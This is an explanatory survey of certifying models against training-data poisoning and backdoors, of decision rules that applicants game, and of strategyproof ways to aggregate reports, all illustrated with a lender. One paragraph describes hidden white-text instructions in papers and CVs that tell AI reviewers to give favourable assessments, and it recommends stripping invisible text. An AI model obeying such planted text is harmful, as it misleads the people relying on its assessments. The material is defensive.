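Neural networks and many simpler models learn by gradient descent. For each batch of records, the training program calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly (the gradient), then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called Abstract Gradient Training. After every step, it calculates lower and upper bounds on each parameter that hold for any change an attacker could make to the data within the budget.

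Suppose a model has one parameter θ, its estimate of the share of borrowers who default, which starts at 0.5. Each batch holds ten records, two of them defaults, and the attacker can change one label per batch. The program therefore sees a default share between 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose also that the gradient is θ minus that share, and that the program subtracts half the gradient from θ. Two updates give

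0.5 − ½ × [0.2, 0.4] = [0.30, 0.40]

[0.30, 0.40] − ½ × [0, 0.3] = [0.15, 0.40]

The second interval is too wide, because the attacker can only move θ to between 0.20 and 0.35. To reach 0.15, θ would have to be 0.4 when the program calculates the gradient and 0.3 when it subtracts the gradient from θ. Interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of θ as unrelated, so the width can only grow. After six updates the interval contains every default rate from 0 to 100%, while the true range settles between 10% and 30%.

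Real training takes smaller steps, so the intervals widen more slowly, but they also widen for two other reasons. The method picks the most harmful records separately for each parameter, although an attacker has to choose one set of records for all of them. It also allows the full budget in every batch, so if the lender's budget is 25 altered records and it trains in five batches of 10,000, the calculation allows for 25 in each.

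If the attacker can add records, the lender also has to cap each record's gradient, both in the calculation and in the actual training, because one absurd application could otherwise have an enormous gradient. The proof also assumes that the attacker can't affect the order of the records, the starting parameters or the training settings. After training, the lender checks a new application against every combination of parameter values within the intervals. If the estimated chance of default stays under 8% for all of them, the approval is certified.

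### What the intervals can certify

The calculation usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. On data about household electricity use, Sosnin and colleagues meaningfully bounded a small network's error even when an attacker could slightly alter every record. For larger networks, they bounded only the final layers. In one test, they trained a network to recognise abnormal retinal scans without examples of the rarest condition. They then retrained its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed that condition and might be poisoned. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's until an attacker could falsify about 600 labels per batch. Backdoors were much harder to rule out, since allowing tiny changes to the scan being classified pushed guaranteed accuracy below 50% even with clean training data.

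The limits are tighter with large batches, few passes through the data and only two possible outcomes, as in a loan decision. In a comparison on handwritten digits, with ten possible answers and only the labels at risk, voting over shards gave stronger guarantees at every budget. However, *Abstract Gradient Training*, a later paper on the method, reports that voting took about 20 hours for 3,000 models, while the intervals took a few seconds.

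The same paper finds the tightest limits for deleted records, because that calculation involves only records the lender already has. A lender could use this to check whether a refusal would stand if up to 25 former borrowers had their data erased.

### Exact updates

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) treats each update as a single optimisation problem. In the one-parameter example, θ must then have the same value throughout the update, so the second interval comes out correctly as 0.20 to 0.35. With more parameters, a solver has to find the minimum and maximum of each one after every update. Only these intervals carry over to the next update, so the method still loses track of how the parameters depend on each other.

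Lorenz and colleagues tested the exact method on 100 points arranged in two interlocking half-circles, using a network with 102 parameters. When every coordinate could shift by 0.01, it certified 81.4% of test points as correct, compared with 69.0% for Abstract Gradient Training, which uses intervals. When the shifts were only 0.0001, Abstract Gradient Training did just as well and took 0.04 seconds per pass through the data, while the exact method took 19. Widening each layer from 20 to 30 neurons made the exact method almost six times slower.

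The exact method can also model errors that follow a rule. Lorenz and colleagues used a health survey of 714 adults to predict how often people visit a doctor, and assumed that anyone who rated their mental health above the lowest level might really have been one level worse. They proved that 91.5% of the test predictions would stay the same despite such errors, but the model was right only 56% of the time, so many of those stable predictions were wrong. A lender might want the same proof for stated incomes, any of which could be one band too high. Voting over shards can't provide it, because every shard might then contain false records. But a file of 50,000 records is far larger than anything in these experiments.

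*Abstract Gradient Training* also describes a version that encodes all of training in one problem. With 128 records, ten parameters and one flipped label, this version cut the total width of the intervals from 340 to 15, and each limit was actually reached by some label flip. The calculation took 54 minutes, compared with two seconds for plain intervals.

### Very wide networks

Very wide neural networks can be analysed without following the training updates, because training a network becomes equivalent to a kernel method as the network gets wider. A kernel method compares a new case with every training record and weights the records by similarity. The similarity measure here is the neural tangent kernel, under which two records are similar if a training step on one would strongly affect the prediction for the other.

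If the lender trains such a network with a squared-error loss, its score for an application is a weighted sum of the training labels:

score = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Each label y is +1 for a repaid loan and −1 for a default, and the weights depend only on the applications. Suppose a positive score means approval, the score is 0.50, and the labels that contribute most to it add 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.05. Flipping a label lowers the score by twice that label's contribution. The certified radius is exactly three flips, because any three lower the score by at most 0.42 and leave the approval in place, while flipping all four of these labels lowers it by 0.52 and reverses the decision.

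With the loss used in support vector machines, the calculation is harder. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) solves it exactly, but only for a few hundred labelled records. It can also certify a whole test set at once, which accounts for the attacker having to use the same false labels against everybody. The faster calculation in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* works on standard image datasets. On small photographs, a vote over ten shards certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more label flips at the median than an ordinary vote over 1,000 shards.

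*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) gives a certificate against altered features and backdoors, based on the same kernel. Rose and Oprea also include *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), which covers networks of linked records, in this family of methods. All these proofs describe an idealised network of unlimited width, which a real network only approximates. A lender can avoid this approximation by using an actual support vector machine, since the certificate for altered features works with any kernel.

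### Random samples and stated confidence

Randomised smoothing trains many models, each on a randomly disturbed copy of the data, and takes the most common decision. The simplest disturbance is to give each model a random sample. Suppose each model learns from 100 records drawn at random from the lender's 50,000, and 62% of all the models that could result would approve a certain application. If a clerk alters 63 records, the chance that a sample contains at least one of them is

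1 − (1 − 63/50,000)^100 ≈ 11.8%

Even if all those models switch to refusal, approval keeps just over 50% of the vote. With 64 altered records, approval might lose its majority, so the radius is 63. A vote over 500 shards with the same 62% support has a radius of 59.

The lender can't train a model on every possible sample, so it has to estimate the 62%. If it trains 10,000 models and 6,200 approve, it can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 60.5%, which supports a radius of about 55. With only 1,000 models, the radius falls to about 37. The certificate holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because there is a 0.1% chance that the lender drew an unusually favourable set of models.

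That chance applies to each decision, so over 20,000 decisions a year, up to 20 certificates could be based on an overestimate. If the lender wants 99.9% confidence in all 20,000 together, it can allow each one a failure chance of one in 20 million, which reduces the radius in this example from 55 to about 49. It should also draw the samples after the file is final and keep them secret, since an attacker who knew them could alter the records that appear most often in them.

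### Hiding small changes in noise

Sampling alone treats every altered record as if it could ruin any model trained on it. That is too pessimistic if the clerk can only raise incomes by 5,000, because random noise can hide much of a change that small. Rose and Oprea combine sampling with noise on the features and random changes to the labels, and can add noise to the new application as well. Their proof groups the samples by the number s of altered records they contain. For bell-shaped noise on the features, one version of the resulting limit is

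largest shift in the vote ≤ sum over s of P(s) × D(√s × ε_f / σ)

P(s) is the chance that a sample contains s altered records, ε_f is the largest change to a record and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. D measures how easily one could tell the noisy original from the noisy altered version, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. (It equals 2Φ(r/2) − 1 for a change of r standard deviations, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.)

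Suppose the clerk alters 250 incomes by up to 5,000 each, and the lender adds noise with a standard deviation of 5,000. About 39% of the samples contain an altered record, so without noise the vote could shift by 39 percentage points. With noise it can shift by at most 16.5, which is small enough to certify an approval that has 70% of the vote. But every model learns from incomes that are typically wrong by several thousand, so fewer may reach the right decision.

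In Rose and Oprea's experiments, adding noise to sampling always lowered accuracy on clean data. It substantially increased the certified radius for digits when each altered image could change by a distance of 1, but hardly helped at a distance of 2. Against backdoors, their method did best at telling 1s from 7s, where it kept certified accuracy above 45% with 2% of the training images altered. An earlier method that added noise without sampling had no useful certified accuracy beyond 0.5%. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for the digits and 1,000 for small photographs, and computed all certificates at 99.9% confidence.

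Noise on labels is riskier, because models learn what to predict only from the labels. If the lender flips each label with probability 40%, one falsified label can make any particular noisy file at most 1.5 times as likely (0.6 divided by 0.4), but the models have to learn from data with about 40% of the outcomes flipped. Rose and Oprea found that label noise helped only on tasks with two classes. On the 1s and 7s, it let them certify some decisions with up to 3.5% of the training data altered. Rosenfeld and others showed in 2020 that for linear classifiers with label noise, the lender can calculate the certificate directly instead of training thousands of models.

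### Privacy as a limit on poisoning

Differential privacy is a way to stop a trained model from revealing much about any one person in its training data. The lender randomises training so that changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where ε is the privacy level. A common method caps each record's gradient and adds noise to every update. An attacker who changes k records can't do more than k attackers who change one each, so

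new probability ≤ e^(kε) × old probability

Suppose ε is 0.1 and training on the clean file has a 1% chance of producing a model that wrongly refuses a particular applicant. Changing ten records can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, and changing 40 can raise it to at most about 55%. At 50 changes the formula gives 148%, so it no longer limits the chance. With a weaker privacy level of ε = 1, this happens at only five changes.

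Many private training methods satisfy differential privacy only up to a small additional probability, which grows with the number of records changed. If this probability is one in 100,000 for one record and ε is 0.1, it adds less than 0.02 percentage points for ten changed records but about half a percentage point for 40.

This guarantee covers every outcome of training. The lender can apply it to one applicant's decision, to the chance that the error rate exceeds 5%, or to a harm that nobody thought of before training. Rose and Oprea report that Ma and others used it in 2019 to certify overall accuracy, and that later work tightened the calculation for several changed records and extended it to single decisions. But the guarantee concerns the probability of getting a bad model, so the model the lender actually trained could still be bad.

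### When to use something other than voting

| Method | What may change | Certainty or confidence | Largest model shown | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract Gradient Training | Features, labels, added or deleted records | Certain | Final layers of a network that steers a car | Under twice normal training |
| MIBP-Cert | Features and labels, including errors that follow a rule | Certain | Main tests used two layers of 20 neurons | Two hard optimisation problems per parameter and update |
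| Tangent kernel | Labels, or features and backdoors | Certain for an idealised network | Infinitely wide networks on small photographs | Fast for labels with the newest method, otherwise a few hundred records |
| Rose and Oprea's smoothing | Features, labels and the new application, but no added or deleted records | Usually 99.9% confidence | Classifiers for digits and small photographs | 1,000 to 10,000 trained models |
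| Differential privacy | Any content of k records | Limits a probability | No size limit in the proof | Accuracy lost to noise |

The lender should prefer interval bounds or exact updates to voting when small errors, such as rounded or slightly inflated incomes, could affect most of its records. The guarantee from a vote over shards depends on how many records changed, regardless of the size of each change, so it can't certify anything when every record might be slightly wrong. Intervals are also useful when the lender can't replace its one model with hundreds, but it should try them on a small model first because they may be too wide to certify anything.

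If only the repayment labels are at risk, a kernel method is worth trying before a large ensemble, either alone or trained on each of about ten shards. Smoothing with noise is better suited to an attacker who can make limited changes to a few hundred records and may also put a trigger in the new application. If whole records may be false, smoothing is a poor choice because sampling alone does about as well. Differential privacy makes most sense for a lender that already trains privately and expects only a handful of bad records.

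I would still use voting, with shards assigned by broker, against the haulage broker with his thousand applications, because the other methods have to allow for a thousand changed records.

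## Choosing a decision rule when applicants adapt to it

A certificate for altered training records does not cover the woman who borrows 5,000 from her sister. Some certificates also allow for small changes to the new application, but they fail for people just below the threshold, who have the most reason to manipulate their applications. For those people, the lender needs a rule that still works after they respond to it. Researchers call this problem strategic classification.

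### A cut-off that allows for gaming

Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the lender publishes its rule and each applicant then responds in the way that serves them best. The lender wants the rule that makes the fewest errors after everyone has responded, where an error is a decision that would be wrong for the applicant's original application.

Suppose the lender gives every applicant a score and wants to approve those whose honest score is at least 60. Approval is worth 1 to each applicant, and each extra point costs c. Nobody pays more than approval is worth, so applicants raise their scores by up to 1/c points. If c is 0.5, they can add up to two points, so a published cut-off of 60 lets in everyone with an honest score above 58.

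The lender can correct for this by raising the cut-off by 1/c, to 62. Someone with an honest 59 would now need three points, at a cost of 1.5, and gives up. Someone with 61 pays 0.5 for one point and gets the loan. The lender approves the same people as it would if nobody gamed, although those between 60 and 62 had to pay for a loan they already deserved. (In Hardt and colleagues' formulas approval is worth 2, because it moves an applicant from −1 to +1, so the same correction there is 2/c.)

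### When some applicants can adapt more cheaply

This correction stops working when applicants' costs differ. Suppose half the applicants pay 0.5 a point, and the other half pay 2 because their relatives have nothing to lend. The first group can gain two points, but the second can gain only half a point. With a cut-off of 62, the lender refuses all the qualified applicants in the second group whose honest scores are between 60 and 61.5.

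The table assumes 100 applicants from each group for every point of honest score. The last column shows the total qualified people spend to reach the cut-off, in units where one approval is worth 1.

| Published cut-off | Unqualified people approved | Qualified people refused | Total errors | Spent by qualified people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 250 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| 60.5 | 150 | 0 | 150 | 31 |
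| 61 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| 62 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 125 |

Every cut-off from 60.5 to 62 produces 150 errors, so a lender that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer any of them. But at 60.5 the lender's only errors are approving unqualified people with low costs, and at 62 its only errors are refusing qualified people with high costs. A lender that loses more from a default than from a lost customer would choose 62, and qualified applicants would spend four times as much as at 60.5.

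Critics of strategic classification call this burden on qualified people its social cost. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) measures it as the share of sound borrowers who pay to adapt. A lender that reports only its error rate will miss this burden, because a qualified applicant who spent 0.9 to get a loan worth 1 counts as a correct approval.

The lender could instead try to minimize errors in whichever group has more of them. In the example, a cut-off of 61.25 produces 75 errors in each group, and any other cut-off produces more in one of them. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) describes an efficient method for finding such rules when there are a few groups with different costs, if those costs meet certain conditions. The lender would still have to know each group's costs.

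### The guarantee and its small print

Real applications have many fields, but Hardt and colleagues show that the problem often comes down to a single cut-off anyway. Their main result covers separable costs, where the price of a change is the value of the new profile minus the value of the old one, and never less than zero:

cost of moving from x to y = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

Suppose it costs an applicant 20 to show another 1,000 in her account and 50 to get another reference letter. If costs are separable, someone with an extra 5,000 and no letter can switch for free to two letters and no extra money, because both profiles cost 100. Whatever rule the lender publishes, applicants will pick the cheapest profile it accepts. The lender therefore loses nothing by setting a single cut-off on each profile's total cost. The algorithm tries each possible cut-off on past applications, works out who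 would reach it, and keeps the one with the fewest errors.

The resulting rule comes within ε of the best possible accuracy under gaming, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of past records m satisfies

2√(ln(m+1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8

With 50,000 records and δ at 5%, ε is about 26 percentage points, so the guarantee is almost useless. Reducing ε to 5 points takes about 1.75 million records. The constants in the proof are probably very pessimistic, since a single cut-off is one of the easiest rules to learn, but a lender that cites the theorem has to use the bound with those constants.

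Even the best possible accuracy may be poor. If applicants can acquire any profile for less than the loan is worth to them, any rule that approves at least one profile ends up approving everyone, so the lender can only choose between lending to everyone and lending to no one. The theorem also assumes that past labels are correct, although people who supply labels or ratings may have their own interests.

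Costs are often not separable, because people can choose between several ways of gaming the rule. An applicant might borrow from a relative or pay an agent to tidy up his accounts, whichever is cheaper. If each of k ways has a separable cost, Hardt and colleagues' extended algorithm still works, but its running time grows as m^k, where m is the number of records. With 50,000 records and three ways of gaming, that is more than 100 trillion steps. Hardt and colleagues also prove that, for general costs, coming very close to the best accuracy is NP-hard, even when the lender knows everyone's true quality.

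### Wrong costs and secret rules

All of this assumes that the lender knows the costs and that applicants see the rule and respond rationally. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, simulated what happens when the lender gets the costs wrong. An ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.27 when nobody responded to it and about 3,960 when people did. A rule built on the correct costs had an error of 1.9. When the lender assumed costs twice as high as the real ones, the error rose to 10.8, still far lower than when the lender ignored gaming.

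The robust rule did badly when nobody gamed, with an error of 9.2. A lender that expects gaming but keeps its rule secret risks the same problem. Suppose raising a score by one point costs each applicant 0.5, only a quarter of applicants find out the cut-off, and there are 100 applicants for every point of honest score. With a cut-off of 62, the lender refuses 150 qualified people who did not know they had to raise their scores. With a cut-off of 60, it approves only 50 unqualified people. If the rule leaks and three-quarters of applicants find out, the lender would refuse 50 qualified people at 62 or approve 150 unqualified people at 60, so 62 becomes the better choice. To choose between the two, the lender needs to know how many applicants have learned the cut-off, which is hard to observe.

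Ghalme and others analysed secret decision rules in 2021. Couto and colleagues note that full secrecy can harm institutions as well as applicants. Hardt and colleagues accept that some cases may still require it, but point out that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, so the rule tends to become less secret as it is used.

People don't always find their best response either. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) proposes replacing the fully rational applicant with a more realistic one. Advice from language models may bring applicants closer to the rational model, because an applicant who can paste her bank statements into a chatbot and ask what to change needs less time and skill to game the rule. Last year's estimates of how much effort gaming takes would then be too high. Thousands of other applicants may also get the same suggestion that week. If the advice is wrong, they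 will spend money on changes that the rule doesn't reward.

### Complicated rules lose their detail

A more flexible model does not solve the problem. Suppose a neural network learns that loans between 9,000 and 10,000 default unusually often, so it refuses them but approves slightly smaller and larger ones. Applicants who know this ask for 8,999 or 10,001, which changes the amount by little more than 500 at most. The network then approves them, though the risk remains. Its accuracy on past data includes the benefit of refusing such loans, so it overstates how well the network will do in use.

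When costs are separable, no rule, however complicated, can do better than applying a single cut-off to cost. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld showed in 2025 that neural networks, which can imitate practically any rule on fixed data, lose this ability once people respond to the rule. Models may therefore rank differently under gaming than on past records, so the lender should compare them after simulating that gaming.

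### Gaming and improvement

So far the lender has treated every change as gaming, but it should welcome some changes, such as paying off a credit card. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) calls these changes improvement.

If applicants can get the same approval by gaming or by improving, they will choose the cheaper option, which is usually gaming. In Couto and colleagues' model of a loan market, improving costs an applicant 5, gaming costs 1 and a loan is worth 50. When lenders with moderate standards could not recognise gaming, unsound applicants always ended up gaming. When they could, 96% of the starting points led to a market in which unsound applicants improved and sound ones paid nothing extra.

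Perfect detection is unrealistic, so the team also tried having strict lenders tell refused applicants how to qualify, while still catching fakes. From an even starting mix, all the unsound applicants improved and about 65% of lenders became strict, but sound borrowers still had to pay to adapt. From some other starting points, the market cycled, with lenders relaxing their standards, faking increasing, lenders becoming stricter and applicants starting to improve again.

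A lender can't learn from past data alone whether a change in an applicant's behaviour makes them more likely to repay. Suppose 4% of borrowers who took a budgeting course defaulted, compared with 8% of the others. The course may have taught them to manage money, or careful people may have been more likely to sign up. The data would look the same in both cases. If the lender starts to favour people with a certificate from the course, more applicants will take it, but defaults will fall only if the first explanation is right. To find out, the lender could offer the course to a random half of its borrowers and compare the default rates of the two halves.

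*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) also distinguishes features that cause the outcome from those merely correlated with it. Applicants who change a causal feature can improve the outcome itself, whereas changing a merely correlated feature shifts the correlation. A rule that uses only causal features can therefore stay accurate after applicants adapt, and can reward changes that help both them and the decision-maker.

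Björkegren and colleagues object that leaving out every other feature amounts to assuming that people can't manipulate the chosen features at all and can manipulate the others without difficulty, whereas most behaviours can be manipulated with some difficulty. A causal feature can also be faked. Income helps people repay, but a forged payslip raises only the income that the lender sees. The lender therefore still has to verify the data, even if it knows exactly what causes repayment.

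### Whether retraining settles down

Many institutions deal with gaming by retraining their models regularly, but each new model changes how people behave, and so changes the data used to train the next one. This is an example of performative prediction, a term from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and others for any prediction that affects the data it is meant to predict.

Repeated retraining settles on a stable rule if people respond weakly enough to changes in it. Suppose a lender sets its cut-off each year at 60 plus the inflation in last year's scores. At a cut-off of 60, applicants inflate their scores by two points, and each point added to the cut-off adds half a point of inflation. The cut-off then rises from 60 to 62, 63 and 63.5, and approaches 64. If each added point caused 1.2 points of inflation instead, the cut-off would rise to 62, 64.4, 67.3 and 70.7, and keep rising.

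Perdomo and others proved a general version of this condition. Repeated retraining converges if

ε × β / γ < 1

Here ε is how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit, β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the data or the parameters, and γ is how strongly the loss curves around its minimum. In the cut-off example, β and γ can both be set to 1, so whether the condition holds depends only on ε, which is either 0.5 or 1.2. A lender can calculate β and γ from its training method, but it has to measure ε by observing how people respond.

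Retraining can also converge too slowly to be useful. In the simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the ordinary regression's error of about 3,960 fell to 626 after one retraining, 8.4 after two and 4.4 after three. It then took a hundred rounds to reach 2.1, while a rule built on the correct costs would have started at 1.9. A lender that waits a year for repayment data will never complete a hundred rounds. When retraining started from the rule with doubled costs, the error fell from 10.8 to 2.5 in two rounds, so even a poor estimate of costs can help a lender avoid the largest early errors.

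Faster retraining by lenders can make widespread faking more likely. In Couto and colleagues' model, lenders and applicants gradually copy whatever has worked best for others like them. Moderate lenders accept faked applications, while strict ones approve only sound borrowers who pay to strengthen their applications. When 85% of applicants are sound, the market ends up either with strict lenders or with moderate lenders and every unsound applicant faking. The share of starting points that led to the outcome with faking rose from 30% when lenders and applicants adapted at the same speed to 52% when lenders adapted five times as fast.

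The payoffs in the model explain why. Once all unsound applicants fake, moderate lenders earn more than strict ones as long as over 44% of sound borrowers leave their applications alone. Sound borrowers do best to leave them alone once over 90% of lenders are moderate. If lenders adapt quickly, over 90% can become moderate before many sound borrowers have started to pay for stronger applications. The moderate lenders then have no reason to change back, although they lose money on every fake.

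By contrast, Zrnic and others found in 2021 that faster updating by a single decision-maker reduced the risk for both sides. Couto and colleagues suggest that competition among lenders may explain the difference. Their model is not supported by field data and allows lenders only two standards, so I would not slow down a retraining schedule because of it, but it is a good reason to check whether gaming falls after each retraining.

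### Measuring what gaming costs

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a field experiment in Kenya that measured how hard it is for people to game a decision rule and tested a rule built on the results. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that base lending decisions on how they use their phones. The team built a similar app and installed it on the phones of 1,557 people in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented the team from making loans, so they paid participants for appearing to have a certain characteristic, such as a high income.

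They first recorded how people used their phones when nothing depended on it. In other weeks, they offered randomly chosen payments for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. They assumed that the cost of a change grows with its square:

cost = ½ × C × (change)²

In this model, a person paid β cents per action changes her behaviour by β/C actions, where C reflects how hard the action is to manipulate. C was about 0.035 for texts sent, 0.48 for calls made and 1.11 for calls received. One cent per action would therefore bring almost 30 more texts, about two more outgoing calls or about one more incoming call. The most skilled tenth of participants found manipulation at least twice as easy as the least skilled tenth.

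The team then compared two kinds of rule, each using at most three behaviours. The standard rule was the best fit to ordinary phone use, while the robust rule also allowed for how people were expected to respond. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) gives updated versions of the income rules in its online appendix. There, the standard rule takes off half a cent for every text sent, which gives people a reason to send about 14 fewer texts a week. The robust rule takes off only a tenth of a cent and relies mostly on outgoing calls, which are harder to change.

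Participants saw either just the characteristic that the app was looking for or the full formula with a calculator. Showing the formula worsened the performance of standard rules by 23% and of robust rules by 9.3%. Both figures are uncertain, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. The robust rule also performed almost as well as the standard one when people could not see the formula. For income, the model predicts a typical error of $3.58 for the robust rule and $3.57 for the standard one if the rule is secret. If the rule is public, the predicted errors are $3.59 and $3.88.

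Secrecy did work in the short term. When participants did not know the formula, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against the direction it rewarded. When they knew it, 75% went in the rewarded direction, though few of the individual estimates were statistically significant. But the team made sure that no one who had seen the formula for a characteristic later faced a secret rule for the same one, which a lender can't do because last year's applicants talk to this year's.

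The experiment also has limits as a guide for lenders, and its comparison between the rules is more convincing than its exact percentages. Phone use explained less than 3% of the differences in income, so even the best rule was a weak predictor. Participants kept what they earned, whereas a borrower has to repay. A few weeks may also be too short for people to discover the easiest ways to game a rule.

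A lender could use the same method on its own applicants. The online appendix describes a version for people the lender sees only once, but the lender would have to vary at random how much each behaviour counts. Similar applicants would be treated differently for a while, which may be hard to defend when the loans matter. It is easier to ask people how hard they would find each change. Their answers greatly understated how much behaviours differ in difficulty, yet the model predicts that a public rule for estimating income would have a typical error of $3.64 if based on those answers, close to the $3.59 if based on measured difficulty.

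### When someone else does the gaming

In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided who was poor enough for certain benefits. Björkegren and colleagues write that Camacho and Conover found in 2011 that manipulation afterwards amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. There were also anecdotes of families hiding belongings and people borrowing and lending children.

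An official who enters the data can raise or lower hundreds of scores with little more effort than one, so a model based on the effort each applicant must make to change their own score would greatly underestimate manipulation. A lender whose staff enter applications and know the cut-off faces the same problem. It can look for an unusual number of scores just above the cut-off and check those applications against original documents. Raising the cut-off would mainly hurt honest applicants, because the staff could enter higher scores.

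Some researchers and job applicants have hidden instructions in papers and CVs, for example in white text, telling AI systems to give a favourable assessment. Such text takes almost no effort to add and no cut-off can correct for it, so before its language model reads a document, the lender should remove anything a human reader could not see.

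## Collecting ratings and reports from people with a stake in the result

The Colombian officials entered data that decided other people's benefits. A lender also relies on people whose reports affect others when it has no repayment records to learn from. Suppose it wants to start lending to food trucks and asks three branch managers what share of those loans will default. Their honest views are 2%, 4% and 9%, and the lender plans to train its model on the average, 5%. The third manager thinks 5% is far too low. He knows the lender will use the average, so he can game it by reporting 21% instead of 9%. That raises the average to the 9% he wanted and poisons the training data.

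If the lender uses the median instead, the result is 4% whether he reports 9% or 21%. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying, whatever the others report. As *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) makes clear, this must hold in every possible situation, so one vote in which lying didn't help doesn't show that a rule is strategyproof.

### Why nobody can gain by lying to a median

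Suppose an odd number of managers report, and each prefers results nearer to his own view. Let m be the median when a particular manager reports honestly. If his view is m, he already has the result he wants. If his view is above m, any other report of m or more leaves the median at m, and a report below m either leaves it there or pulls it down, away from his view. The same argument works in reverse if his view is below m, so no false report helps him.

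With an even number of reports, people usually average the two middle values, and the proof fails. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, give the example of two people who want 0 and 1. If both report truthfully, the result is 0.5, but the first person can get 0 by reporting −1. Always taking the lower of the two middle values solves this.

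The median resists outliers, as the lender saw when cleaning its data, but it can be less accurate than the average. If 51 managers report 0% and 49 report 10%, the median is 0%, and its total squared error is almost twice that of the average. The median's total squared error is never more than twice the average's, and no strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower ratio without using chance.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

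The proof doesn't hold for all preferences. Suppose the third manager likes 9% best, then 2%, and likes 4% least, perhaps because 4% would bring in a competitor. He can report 1% instead of 9%, which moves the median from 4% to 2%.

When people may rank the options in any order, almost every rule has this problem. Suppose nine managers vote on three software suppliers. Four prefer A, four prefer B and one prefers C, and ties go to A. The manager who prefers C would rather have B than A, so she votes for B, and B wins. Gibbard proved in 1973, and Satterthwaite in 1975, that if a rule doesn't use chance and is strategyproof for all possible preferences, it either always picks the same voter's favourite or has at most two possible winners.

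A lender that wants honest reports therefore has to give something up. It can use the median where it has good reason to think people want results near their own view, accept a less accurate rule such as following one person picked at random, or use payments.

The best-known payment scheme is VCG, named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. Each person states what each option is worth to them, the option with the highest total wins, and everyone pays for the loss their report causes the others. Suppose two branches value supplier A at 30,000 and 20,000, and a third values supplier B at 60,000. B wins, and the third branch pays 50,000. If B were worth only 40,000 to that branch, it would have lost 10,000 by claiming 60,000.

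*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes similar payments for people who rate a language model's answers. Where nobody can check the truth, it points to peer prediction, which bases each person's payment on how their report relates to other people's.

### Regression and classification

A model usually makes many predictions, so the lender needs more than one median. Suppose each branch manager reports next year's expected loan demand, and the lender fits a linear formula to these reports using public facts about each branch. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia showed in 2010 that no manager can gain by lying if the lender minimises the total absolute error, each manager reports one number, and each wants an accurate prediction for his own branch. By definition, no other linear formula fits the reports with a lower total absolute error.

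Most people measure regression by squared error, and for years nobody knew how much strategyproofness costs on that measure. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, settled the question. Their rule gives more weight to branches whose predictions the formula can change most easily, and its squared error is at most

d + 1 times the smallest possible

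where d is the number of coefficients. No strategyproof rule can guarantee less, even if it picks at random among strategyproof rules. With ten coefficients, the squared error could be 11 times the minimum, which makes the typical error about 3.3 times as large. If managers only have to do best by honesty on average, and care about absolute error, a different random rule brings the factor down to 1.83. If they care about squared error, it stays at 11.

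In a 2015 laboratory study, people misreported more under ordinary regression than under a strategyproof rule. But strategyproof rules of this kind assume that people want accurate predictions, and many don't. Store managers at the clothing chain Zara often asked for more stock than they needed when popular items were scarce. A manager who wants as much stock as possible will report a huge number under any of these rules. The rule limits how far he can move the result, but the company doesn't learn what he knows about demand.

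*Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) summarises work by Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, who found good strategyproof rules for yes-or-no decisions when there are only two possible classifiers or when everyone labels the same cases. If everyone labels the same cases, the lender can pick one rater at random and use the classifier that best fits that rater's labels. Nobody gains by lying, because a rater's labels count only when the lender picks that rater.

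A short argument limits the loss. Suppose the best classifier overall disagrees with rater i on a share dᵢ of the cases and with rater j on a share dⱼ. If the lender picks i, the classifier it uses disagrees with i on at most dᵢ, since it fits i at least as well. It therefore differs from the best classifier on at most 2dᵢ of the cases, and disagrees with j on at most 2dᵢ + dⱼ. Averaged over all n raters, and counting only dᵢ when i and j are the same person, the error is at most

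3 − 2/n times the smallest possible

With ten raters, the error could be 28% when the best possible error is 10%. According to *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (2024), Meir and his co-authors proved that no random strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower ratio between the two.

### Opinions on several questions at once

If each person reports several numbers, the lender can take the median of each one. This is strategyproof if people judge each number separately, but the combined result may make no sense. For example, if three managers each want to spend the whole budget on a different project, every median is zero and nothing gets funded.

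The geometric median avoids this. It is the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's reports, and it would give each project a third of the budget. It loses no accuracy by that measure, but it is not strategyproof. El-Mhamdi and colleagues picture each person pulling the result towards their report with equal force. A person can change the direction of their pull by reporting a different point. In one simple example, this brings the result about 13% closer to what the person wants. They also prove that no single limit on this advantage holds in every situation.

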